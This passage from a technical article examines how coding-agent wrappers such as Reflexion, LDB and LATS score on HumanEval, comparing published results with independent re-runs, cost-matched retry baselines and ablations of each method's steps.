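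| GPT-3.5 in the LDB experiments, no debugger | 73.8% | 25.7 | The baseline: model version, prompt and perhaps other details |
| LDB on GPT-3.5's own programs | 82.9% | 9.1 | The debugging loop |
| LDB on Reflexion's programs | 95.1% | 12.2 | The author of the seed programs |

More than half of the gap existed before any loop ran. Zhong and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, took their prompts from the Self-Debugging paper and included the visible tests. The letter describes its baseline only as "zero shot", so readers cannot tell how much of the 25.7 points came from the model version and how much from the prompt. The benchmark may also have differed, because *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) refers to a modified version of HumanEval that came with LDB.

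The gains from the other two steps depend on their order. Replacing the seed programs first adds 17.7 points, from 73.8% to 91.5%, and LDB then adds 3.6. So the loop contributed between 3.6 and 9.1 points, less than a fifth of the total.

Even a 3.6-point gain is interesting. GPT-3.5 solved a net six of the 14 problems that a GPT-4 system had left unsolved, presumably because it could see real variable values. This is evidence that a weak model can be a useful debugger, but Ng's readers would have taken the number to mean that a weak model can score 95% at writing programs.

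In the LDB experiments on HumanEval, a better model helped more than a better workflow, the reverse of the comparison in Ng's letter. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to write the programs, with no debugger, raised the score by 13.4 points. Adding LDB to GPT-3.5 raised it by 9.1, leaving GPT-3.5 with the debugger behind GPT-4 without it. The loop still produced a modest gain, and Ng's broader forecast about agents didn't depend on the 95.1% figure.

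### Four scores for GPT-4 alone

The GPT-4 baseline in Ng's letter has the same problem as the GPT-3.5 one. *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024) also gives 67.0% for GPT-4 on HumanEval, and *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (2023) gives 67.6%. Reflexion and LDB started from much higher scores. The last column of the table below subtracts each baseline from Reflexion's 91.0%. Rows labeled only "GPT-4" contain scores reported without a more specific model version.

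| Source of the baseline | Model version | Prompt | GPT-4 alone | Apparent gain from Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Batch | GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 67.0% | 24.0 points |
| *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* | GPT-4 | Same settings as the wrapper in that paper | 67.6% | 23.4 points |
| Shinn and colleagues | GPT-4 | Zero-shot, one sample | 80.1% | 10.9 points |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4, November 2023 preview | Self-Debugging prompts, with the visible tests | 87.2% | 3.8 points |

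Only the third row compares two scores from the same experimenters. The others compare a wrapper score from one project with a baseline from another, and Reflexion looks like either a breakthrough or a minor improvement depending on the baseline. The 3.8-point gain is as unreliable as the 24.0-point gain, because the GPT-4 preview came out after the Reflexion experiments and Reflexion might have scored higher with it.

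Some later accounts repeat the larger number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares Reflexion's 91% with a baseline of 67% and concludes that written self-criticism can substitute for changing a model's weights. Against the baseline that Shinn and colleagues measured, the gain is less than half as large. Their paper lists that baseline as 80.1% in the results table but 82% in the discussion.

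Papers also sometimes label the model behind a result differently. Shinn and colleagues list a GPT-3.5 score of 65.8% for CodeT, an earlier method, while *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* lists the same CodeT score under Codex. A reader who collects "GPT-3.5" results from several papers may therefore be collecting results from different models.

Jadhav and colleagues tested 27 prompts on HumanEval+, which gives a rough idea of how much of such a spread could come from the prompt alone. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 75.0% to 87.8%. The range for o3-mini was much wider, from 59.8% to 91.5%, and the lowest score came from the baseline prompt. A developer who used that prompt for the unwrapped model and the best one inside a wrapper could report a gain of 31.7 points even if the wrapper's loop had no effect. GPT-4.1 was less sensitive to the prompt, with a range of 6.1 points.

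This can happen without any dishonesty, because developers have good reason to spend weeks refining their own system's prompts and little reason to do the same for the baseline. A builder's report is most convincing when both scores come from the same model version, prompt style and test procedure, as in the LDB experiments with GPT-3.5. Such a report can show that the wrapper beat that baseline on those problems, but usually not that it beats a simpler way of using the same number of model calls, because few builders had an incentive to look for one.

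Published descriptions can also omit settings that affect the result. When other researchers re-ran LATS, the tree-search wrapper, its developers told them it used up to six model-written tests per problem with GPT-3.5 but up to four with GPT-4. According to the *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, the LATS paper did not mention this difference. The developers had also evaluated LATS on a subset of HumanEval. In the re-run, one of the problems they had left out kept the GPT-3.5 version running for more than five hours.

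### AgentCoder and more recent systems

Several later wrappers tried to improve model-written tests, whose poor quality had hurt Reflexion on MBPP. AgentCoder, a 2024 system by Huang and colleagues, uses separate model roles to write the code and the tests. In the letter that recommended LDB, Ng reported that this worked better than having one role do both. He suggested that a role that has just written a program may design tests around it and miss the cases the program doesn't handle.

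Separate roles prevent the model from basing the tests on the program, but a model that misreads the problem can still make the same mistake in both roles. AgentCoder also compares two wrappers with each other, so its finding is evidence about how to design a wrapper but little evidence of how much either one adds to the model.

In *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated a more elaborate system on HumanEval and other benchmarks. Their base models included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which was by then several generations old. The wrapper gives each model-written test a weight, then scores a program by adding up the weights of the tests it passes and dividing by the total weight of all the tests. With three tests weighted 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, a program that passes only the first two scores 2.0/2.5, or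 0.8.

Every test starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the wrapper lowers the weight of tests that high-scoring programs fail, on the assumption that the tests are more likely to be wrong than the programs. This helps when most of the good programs fail a faulty test, but not when the programs and the tests contain the same error, because the programs then pass.

In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) present PerfOrch, a system that uses one model to write a program and may use another to repair it. They tested it on HumanEval-X, which extends the 164 HumanEval problems to five programming languages. In a preliminary study on the Python version, GPT-4o solved 95.1% of the problems in a single call, about the same score that Ng had attributed to a loop in his letter. Using the best model for each stage, GPT-4o for writing and Claude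 3.7 Sonnet for debugging, raised this to 98.2%, or five more problems. Taking the most common output from three models solved 97.6%, only one problem fewer than the two-model pair.

Like ExecuGraph, PerfOrch has access to the hidden tests. It runs each candidate on the full evaluation test suite and accepts the first one that passes. If a candidate fails, PerfOrch makes the error log available to later stages.

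The results for Rust, which is harder for these models, show how the choice of model can also inflate one wrapper's lead over another. PerfOrch solved 91.5% of the Rust problems, and the strongest of three rival wrappers solved 79.3%. All the rivals ran on GPT-4o, which was the weakest at Rust of the three models in the preliminary study, solving 69.5% in a single call. Grok 3 solved 83.5% in a single call, more than any of the rival wrappers. PerfOrch could choose among models for each problem, so part of its 12.2-point lead probably came from access to models that write better Rust. Its lead over Grok 3 with no wrapper is 7.9 points. Two of the rivals, MapCoder and CodeSIM, also had less information, since they are designed to check their programs only on the sample cases in the problem description.

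## Independent re-runs against simple baselines

Few developers had compared their wrappers with simpler methods on the same budget. In April 2024, a group at Princeton University made that comparison on HumanEval for three published wrappers, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, and later reported the results in *AI Agents That Matter*. With GPT-4, the best published wrapper solved 93.3% of the problems, while a simple loop that asked the model again, with a little more randomness on later tries, solved 93.2% for less than half the money.

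### The wrappers and the baselines

The researchers chose wrappers from a public HumanEval leaderboard whose developers had shared their code. They also included Reflexion, which wasn't on the leaderboard, because of its high reported score. AgentCoder ranked first, but the researchers found no link to its code at the time, so the results don't cover it.

The researchers ran every system five times on all 164 problems, with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. They recorded the mean accuracy and the mean API cost of one pass through the benchmark. To test the models without a wrapper, they used the single-call prompt from LDB's code, which includes the visible tests.

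They then added three very short wrappers. *Retry* sends the same prompt up to five times at temperature zero, where the answers still vary a little, and stops at the first program that passes the visible tests. *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature from 0 on the first try to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two. *Escalation* starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and each time a program fails a visible test it moves on to the next model, first GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4. All three amount to resampling, since none shows a model its failed program.

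### How LATS searches

Reflexion and LDB improve one program at a time, while LATS keeps a tree of candidates and can go back to an earlier one. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that has worked well in games such as Go. On a programming problem, the search goes roughly like this:

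1. The wrapper moves down the tree from the problem description, choosing the most promising branch at each level.
2. The model writes several new programs from that point, and the wrapper runs them on tests.
3. The model reads the test results and gives each program a score, which the wrapper combines with a measure of how far the model's samples agree.
4. The wrapper follows the best candidate to a finished attempt and uses the outcome to update the value of every node on the path.
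5. If the attempt failed, the model writes a reflection, much as in Reflexion, and later prompts include it.

The search stops when a program passes or the wrapper reaches its limit. To choose a branch in the first step, the wrapper computes

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the average result from that branch so far, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Suppose w is 1 and the parent has had six visits. A branch with a value of 0.8 and five visits gets 0.8 + 0.60 = 1.40. A branch with a value of 0.5 and one visit gets 0.5 + 1.34 = 1.84, so the search tries the weaker-looking branch next.

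The Princeton group used settings from the LATS developers, with three new programs per expansion and up to eight iterations. The model also has to score programs, write tests and write reflections, so each problem takes many calls. With GPT-4, LATS cost about 82 cents per problem, compared with 1.2 cents for a single call.

### Accuracy and cost

The table lists the systems in order of accuracy with the 2024 models. Brackets show the lowest and highest of the five runs, and costs are for all 164 problems. The last two columns come from a second round with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

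| System | Accuracy, 2024 models | Cost | Accuracy, 2023 models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 | 75.2% | $0.04 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 | 80.2% (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 | 82.1% | $0.68 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% (78.7–83.5) | $9.49 | 77.4% | $8.97 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 | 87.6% | $0.42 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
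| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 | 83.5% | $360.02 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 debugging Reflexion's programs | 88.9% (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 | 86.7% | $8.71 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 debugging GPT-4's programs | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 | 88.7% | $3.20 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| LDB, GPT-4 debugging Reflexion's programs | 92.9% (91.5–95.1) | $7.26 | 90.5% | $18.01 |
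| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 | 91.2% | $9.31 |

Reflexion and LATS both scored slightly lower on average than GPT-4 alone, and LATS cost about 70 times as much. Using GPT-3.5 to debug Reflexion's programs, which is probably where the 95.1% in Andrew Ng's letter came from, averaged 88.9%, also slightly below a single call to GPT-4.

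Warming beat GPT-4 alone by 3.6 points, or about six problems, for an extra 52 cents. If a later call costs about as much as an average first call, that pays for about 44 extra calls across the benchmark. Each additional problem solved cost about 9 cents with warming and 73 cents with LDB. The worst warming run beat the best run of GPT-4 alone, so the gain from resampling is unlikely to be due to one lucky run. But all five runs used the same 164 problems, so their spread can't be used to predict how the systems would rank on other problems.

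Escalation tries cheaper models before GPT-4. With the 2024 models, it scored 4.6 points below GPT-4 alone, because the wrapper sometimes accepted an incorrect solution from a cheaper model and stopped before reaching GPT-4. With the 2023 models, it scored 1.1 points above GPT-4 alone. In both rounds, it cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 alone.

The researchers ran the second round on older models because newer ones might have seen more of HumanEval in training. The results were similar. Warming again beat GPT-4 alone, by 4.1 points, and LDB with GPT-4 beat warming by 0.6 points, or one problem. But Reflexion did much worse this time, scoring 6.3 points below GPT-4 alone. HumanEval had been public for almost two years by June 2023, so this check can't rule out contamination.

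### The accuracy-cost frontier

Two systems are hard to rank when one is more accurate and the other is cheaper. The usual tool is a Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both accuracy and cost. Reflexion is not on the frontier, because the warming baseline is both cheaper and more accurate.

The Princeton group used a slightly stricter version, which allows for mixtures. Anyone with two systems, A and B, can send each problem to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The expected results are

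cost = p × cost(A) + (1 − p) × cost(B)

accuracy = p × accuracy(A) + (1 − p) × accuracy(B).

On a graph of accuracy against cost, the mixtures form the straight line between A and B, and any system below that line is off the frontier. GPT-4 alone costs $1.93 and solves 89.6% of the problems, and no single system in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. But sending 76% of the problems to warming and 24% to escalation would cost about the same and solve about 91.2%.

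Based on the averages for the 2024 models, the frontier runs from GPT-3.5 alone to escalation, then warming, then LDB with GPT-4. Moving from warming to LDB costs another $3.91 and gains a tenth of a percentage point, about a sixth of one problem, which is well within the variation between runs.

These dollar figures are from April 2024 and long out of date. The ratios between GPT-4 systems should have changed less, since nearly all of their cost comes from the same model. Escalation's cost depends on the relative prices of four models, so its place on the graph could change a lot. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends also reporting token counts so readers can apply current prices.

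### Complexity, retrying and the missing GPT-3.5 baseline

Warming and retry are wrappers too, and with GPT-4 both did better than a single call. The experiment therefore casts doubt only on the value that reflection, tree search and step-by-step debugging add over a simple loop of retries.

LDB gives the cleanest comparison because LDB with GPT-4 and warming use the same model, the same visible tests and the same single-call prompt for the first program. The main difference is that after a failure, LDB debugs the program, while warming draws up to four new ones. Their scores were a tenth of a point apart, so debugging seems to have added almost nothing over drawing new programs for GPT-4 on this benchmark.

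The case against Reflexion and LATS is less clear because both rely on model-written tests, whereas the simple baselines use the visible tests. Reflexion's low score could come from bad tests rather than a weakness in written reflections, and the re-run did not separate the two. Reflexion has also done better on other kinds of task. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents*, Simhadri (2026) compared the accuracy of several methods at different token budgets, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on question answering, fact-checking and school mathematics. Reflexion reached the highest accuracy on at least some of these tasks.

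LDB raised GPT-3.5's score from 73.9% to 80.2%, a gain of about ten problems, and the ranges for the two don't overlap. It also cost more than 12 times as much, enough to pay for a dozen plain GPT-3.5 calls on every problem. The researchers did not run retry or warming with GPT-3.5, so this experiment can't show whether a weaker model benefits from LDB's debugging or only from having more attempts. Escalation was cheaper and more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5, which matters to a buyer, but it calls GPT-4 on the hardest problems, so its score is little evidence of what GPT-3.5 can do.

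The paper describes retrying as one of several "scientifically meaningless methods" for raising accuracy. That description fits the aims of a researcher who wants to know whether a new idea works, but a user who already has tests may be happy to pay 52 cents for six more correct programs.

The peer-reviewed version of *AI Agents That Matter*, from May 2025, also softens one of the paper's conclusions. A paragraph heading in the 2024 version refers to a "lack of evidence" that planning, reflection and debugging cause the gains. The 2025 heading refers to a "lack of clarity" instead, and the paper adds OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a counterexample. In tests by the research group Epoch AI, o1 did better than GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the computation each used. So deliberate checking can help when a model has been trained to do it, but this doesn't show that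 prompting an older model to reflect helps too.

### Published scores and re-run scores

The re-runs also show how well the published numbers hold up.

| System | Published score | Mean of five re-runs | Range of re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 debugging Reflexion's programs | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
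| LDB, GPT-3.5 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 debugging GPT-4's programs | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
| GPT-4 alone, as listed for the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

Four of the six published wrapper scores are higher than all five re-runs of the same system. If a published score were just another run, it would beat all five about one time in six. Model versions differ between the papers and the re-runs, which makes this comparison a little less clear. For LDB with GPT-3.5, the June 2023 model is the fairer match, because both the original LDB paper and the second round of *AI Agents That Matter* used it. With that model, the re-runs averaged 82.1%, close to the published 82.9%. LDB's gain over the plain model was 6.9 points, compared with 9.1 in the original paper, so the re-runs reproduced most of the published gain.

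Some of the other gaps have identifiable causes. Three of the 164 HumanEval problems have no visible tests. This doesn't affect a model answering in one call, but it leaves many wrappers with nothing to run. The LDB team wrote tests for these problems, and the Princeton group used them. The Reflexion team dropped the problems without reporting it. At a score of 91.0%, leaving out three problems can raise the result by at most 1.7 points, which is a small error but larger than some of the differences between wrappers on the leaderboard.

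The LATS evaluation left out the same three problems and a fourth. It also skipped some of the hidden tests, so it counted some wrong programs as correct. In the re-run, skipping those tests raised the score by 3 points on average, about half of the gap between 94.4% and 88.0%.

The LDB paper's baseline was too low. According to the Princeton group, the paper gave GPT-4 alone a score of 75.0%, well below the lowest of the five re-runs. Against that baseline, having GPT-3.5 debug GPT-4's programs appears to add 14.6 points, but in the re-run it added 1.4. Another version of the LDB paper, presumably corrected, gives a baseline of 87.2%, which reduces the apparent gain to 2.4 points.

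The developers of LDB and LATS responded to a draft of the Princeton paper. LDB's developers agreed that GPT-4 had written the Reflexion programs behind their 95.1% result, which their paper attributed to GPT-3.5, and said they would correct it. The LATS developers said they had removed the fourth problem because some of its tests caused an execution error, and they promised an update. The later conference version of the LATS paper reports 92.7% instead of 94.4%. They appear to have restored the missing problems, since 151 out of 160 is 94.4% and 152 out of 164 is 92.7%.

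The Princeton researchers mostly blame the lack of a standard procedure. HumanEval's designers built it for models that answer in one call, so each wrapper team had to adapt it on its own. The leaderboard then listed the results side by side as if all the teams had used the same procedure.

### Harder tasks and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HumanEval problems are short, so a model that fails one can simply rewrite the whole function. Starting over discards much more work on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench, which involve fixing real issues in existing software projects. *AI Agents That Matter* acknowledges that planning and debugging may be more useful on such tasks.

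The group's next project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), provides some evidence on this. It runs many models and wrappers through the same evaluation software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover software engineering, contest programming, scientific computing, web tasks and customer service, but do not include HumanEval.

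On two of the coding-related benchmarks, the researchers compared a wrapper designed for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised wrapper was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. This supports the idea that engineering effort helps on harder tasks. But the general-purpose wrapper cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons, so extra spending may explain part of the specialised wrappers' lead.

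Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs for particular behaviours. Agents that checked their results, for example by writing unit tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they would have solved anyway.

Other results look more like the HumanEval ones. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website lists two systems tied for first place at 9.2%: o3 in a wrapper with tools, which cost $111.11, and o4-mini with a single prompt and no wrapper, which cost $1.74. The models differ, so this isn't a clean test of the wrapper, but it shows that a cheap single-call entry can match an expensive agent on a benchmark where systems fail almost every problem.

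Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher who contacted the group, found the largest wrapper effect. HAL had tested Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, a wrapper built for that benchmark. Carlini found that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and the group confirmed this in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

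| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

The newer Opus model did worse than the older one with CORE-Agent but much better with Claude Code. The group did not know why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Either explanation would make it risky to rank models by running them all in one standard wrapper, as HAL had done.

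Correcting the grading then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. For instance, the automatic grader had rejected valid answers over tiny rounding differences, and one task depended on a dataset that was no longer online. These errors had gone unnoticed partly because earlier agents scored too low for anyone to inspect the last few failures. They made a wrapper look worse than it was, unlike the scoring errors in LATS, which had inflated a wrapper's results.

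HAL doesn't repeat the HumanEval experiment on harder tasks. Its main study does not include the retry or warming wrappers, so the specialised wrappers were never compared with a simple loop on the same budget. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which reused HAL's data, notes that each HAL benchmark has only two wrappers. The HAL group has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard and is working on measures of reliability instead.

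A retry baseline would also be harder to build for many of these tasks. Warming works on HumanEval because nearly every problem comes with example tests that a program can fail. Bug reports for large projects often include no such test, and without one there is no signal for when to stop retrying.

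## Which step produces the gain: ablations and equal-budget experiments

The Princeton re-runs did not show which part of Reflexion caused its low score. An ablation can help identify it by removing one step from a wrapper and measuring how far the score falls. The Reflexion and LDB papers both include ablations. Later researchers ran stricter experiments that gave a simpler method as many attempts as the full wrapper.

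### Taking Reflexion and LDB apart

Shinn and colleagues ran their ablation with GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, in a Rust translation.

| Version | Model-written tests | Written reflection | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | No | No | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | No | Yes | 52% | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | Yes | No | 60% | 30 |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% | 34 |

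Without tests, the loop had no signal to stop early, so the model kept revising its programs and made harmful edits. With tests but no reflections, the tests caught errors, but the model's fixes did not address them. Shinn and colleagues took this as evidence that trial-and-error debugging without reflection is ineffective on harder tasks.

That conclusion rests on four problems, each worth two percentage points. In the best case for reflection, the full loop solved the same 30 problems as the version without reflection, plus four more. If reflection made no difference and chance decided each of those four, all four would still favour the same version one time in eight. The 52% is also hard to interpret, because removing the tests removes both the failure details and the signal to stop.

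Zhong and colleagues instead varied how much of a failed run LDB recorded. GPT-3.5 went from 121 solved problems to 136 with the usual block-by-block record. It solved 132 with the variable values after every line, and 131 with only the values at the start and end of each function. Both of these results were slightly below Self-Debugging's 133. Since the version that recorded only the start and end values still solved ten more problems than GPT-3.5 alone, ten of the 15 extra problems did not depend on seeing inside the function.

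Resampling against the same visible tests and Self-Debugging both levelled off after two or three rounds, while LDB kept improving, to 82.9% after ten rounds and 84.1% after twenty. This is some evidence that a weaker model benefits from LDB's debugging and not only from more attempts, a possibility the Princeton group did not test.

The comparison is by rounds, though, and a round of LDB takes two model calls while a round of resampling takes one. After ten rounds, LDB may have used 21 calls and resampling 11. Ten more samples might not have helped resampling, since its curve was already flat. But a curve also flattens early if the temperature is so low that the new programs are nearly the same as the old ones.

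### Self-correction and model-written tests

Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models cannot reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Zhong and colleagues use this to explain why Self-Debugging levels off so soon. The claim also fits Reflexion's drop from 60% to 52% without tests, and the drop of almost 29 points in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* when a second call revised every draft.

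Model-written tests are an intermediate case. The program's output is real, but the expected answers come from the same model that wrote the program. Shinn and colleagues measured how often such tests were misleading:

| Benchmark | Wrong programs among those that passed | Correct programs among those that failed | Change with Reflexion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 1% | 40% | +10.9 |
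| MBPP, Python | 16% | 59% | −3.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest, Rust | 13% | 37% | +8.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | 16% | 51% | +4.5 |

The Reflexion paper attributes the method's loss on MBPP in Python to a high rate of false positives, which are wrong programs that passed the tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was about the same on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion improved the score. A false positive also leaves a wrong program in place, which limits the gain but can't push the score below that of the first drafts. The score can fall below that level only if the loop breaks correct programs, and it revises a correct program only when that program fails a faulty test. These false alarms were most common on MBPP in Python.

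In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of faulty tests more directly. They had four models write ten tests for each problem and repair any program that failed, for up to two rounds. Then they repeated the experiment with correct tests. These are the HumanEval scores when the model saw the details of the failed test:

| Model | First draft | After repair with correct tests | After repair with its own tests |
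|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 84.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

Every model improved with correct tests and got worse with tests it wrote itself. The main problem with the self-written tests was wrong expected outputs. For GPT-4o, 97.6% of the test inputs were valid, but only 89.8% of the expected outputs were right. In the odd-numbers problem, a test input is just a list of numbers, but working out the expected output means solving the problem. With ten tests per problem, only 59% of GPT-4o's test suites had no wrong expected outputs.

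Faulty test suites do more damage when the model is good at the task. GPT-4o's first draft was wrong on 8% of the problems, while 41% of its test suites contained a wrong expected answer. Even if every wrong draft came with a faulty suite, about a third of the problems would still have a correct draft and a suite that rejects it, so false alarms would outnumber real errors by at least four to one. GPT-4o handled the false alarms well and lost only one problem overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 12.

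Claude did better when the loop told it only that its program was wrong than when it also showed the failed test, scoring 93.3% after two rounds. In another version, the models saw the variable values during a run, as in LDB, but not the expected answer or whether the program had passed. After one round, three of the four models solved one or two more problems, and the fourth, Claude, solved one fewer.

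On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, GPT-4o's first drafts were right 46.0% of the time, so a failed test was more likely to mean a real error. Its score rose to 49.1% after two rounds of repair, again without seeing the failed test. The other three models did not improve.

These results make Reflexion's HumanEval gain look a little odd. Llama 3 70B started from almost the same score as GPT-4 did in the Reflexion experiments, but it lost six points, while GPT-4 gained eleven. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' suggestion that Reflexion's loop used the hidden tests to decide which programs to repair. But the models and prompts differed, and GPT-4 may have been better at recognising a bad test.

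### How retrying can look like skill

In all of these ablations, the full loop makes more model calls than the versions it is compared with. GPT-4 alone gets one call per problem, while Reflexion gets further calls to write tests, reflect and rewrite. Removing the reflections also removes the calls that produce them. None of the ablations measures how well the model would do if it used the same number of calls to start again.

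Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving each problem in a benchmark, every try is independent, and the wrapper has a perfect way to check the result. With five tries, it solves

1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99

of the problems. A wrapper that ignored every error message and kept drawing, as the Princeton group's retry and warming wrappers did, would raise the score from 60% to 99%.

Real benchmarks contain a mixture of easy and hard problems. Suppose the model always solves half of them, solves a quarter with a chance of 0.4, and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is still 60%, but five tries now reach only

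0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.73.

Suppose a self-repair loop makes five tries and scores 80%. It gains 20 points over a single call in both cases. But it does much worse than retrying in the first case and beats retrying by seven points in the second, where it must have solved some problems that the model never solves by retrying. Only the second result is evidence that reading the errors helped.

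The pass@1 score alone doesn't show how much retrying would help, so the experimenter has to draw the extra samples and count how many problems they solve. Assuming that every problem has the average chance of being solved gives an upper limit on the score from retrying, because it ignores problems that the model almost never solves. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. If it had had that chance on every problem, a hundred samples per problem would have solved practically all of them, but they solved about 70%.

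### Repair trees with equal numbers of programs

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared self-repair with plain sampling at equal numbers of programs. Their method builds what they call a repair tree:

1. The model writes several programs from the problem description.
2. The wrapper runs them on the tests and stops if one passes.
3. For each failed program, the model gets the error message, explains the mistake and writes a corrected program. It may do this several times for the same failure.
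4. The wrapper runs the corrected programs and counts the problem as solved if any of them passes.

A tree with n first drafts and r repairs of each contains n + n × r programs. Five drafts with three repairs each make 20 programs, so the baseline for that tree is 20 fresh samples from the same model.

On HumanEval, the best trees beat the baseline by up to 3% for GPT-3.5 and up to 10% for Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters. These gains are relative, so a 3% improvement on a baseline of 90% would be 2.7 percentage points. GPT-3.5 was already close to the maximum score. At small budgets, the gains were tiny or absent, and extra repairs of the same draft often lowered the pass rate.

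GPT-4's results depended on how the tree was divided between drafts and repairs. On APPS, the harder benchmark from the Codex experiments, ten drafts with one repair of each did 5% better than plain sampling. Two drafts with ten repairs of each did 3% worse, even though the tree was slightly larger. More drafts improve the odds that at least one is close enough to fix.

Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations were holding repair back, so they had stronger models write them. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs worked when it explained its own errors, compared with 20.1% when GPT-3.5 explained them and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. Code Llama wrote the repairs in all three cases, so the improvement reflects the value of good feedback more than Code Llama's own ability.

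Human feedback helped GPT-4 as well. Sixteen people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote 80 explanations of the errors in 40 failed GPT-4 programs for APPS problems. GPT-4 then produced 25 repairs for each explanation. Its success rate was 52.6% with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. The human explanations rarely gave away the code, as only two contained any beyond single-line expressions. Olausson and colleagues judged seven of them obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The participants had seen some of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, which may account for part of their advantage.

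Both repair and plain sampling used the full test set, including the tests that decide the score. This keeps the comparison fair, but the pass rates are closer to pass@k than to what a user with three visible tests could expect.

### Blind retries as a placebo

A repair prompt contains the model's failed program and the test results, and either could affect the next attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated their effects with a design borrowed from drug trials. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models tried the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and had up to eight retries after a failure. One group of retries used a placebo prompt containing only the failed program and a notice that it was wrong.

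| What the model gets on a retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test result | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

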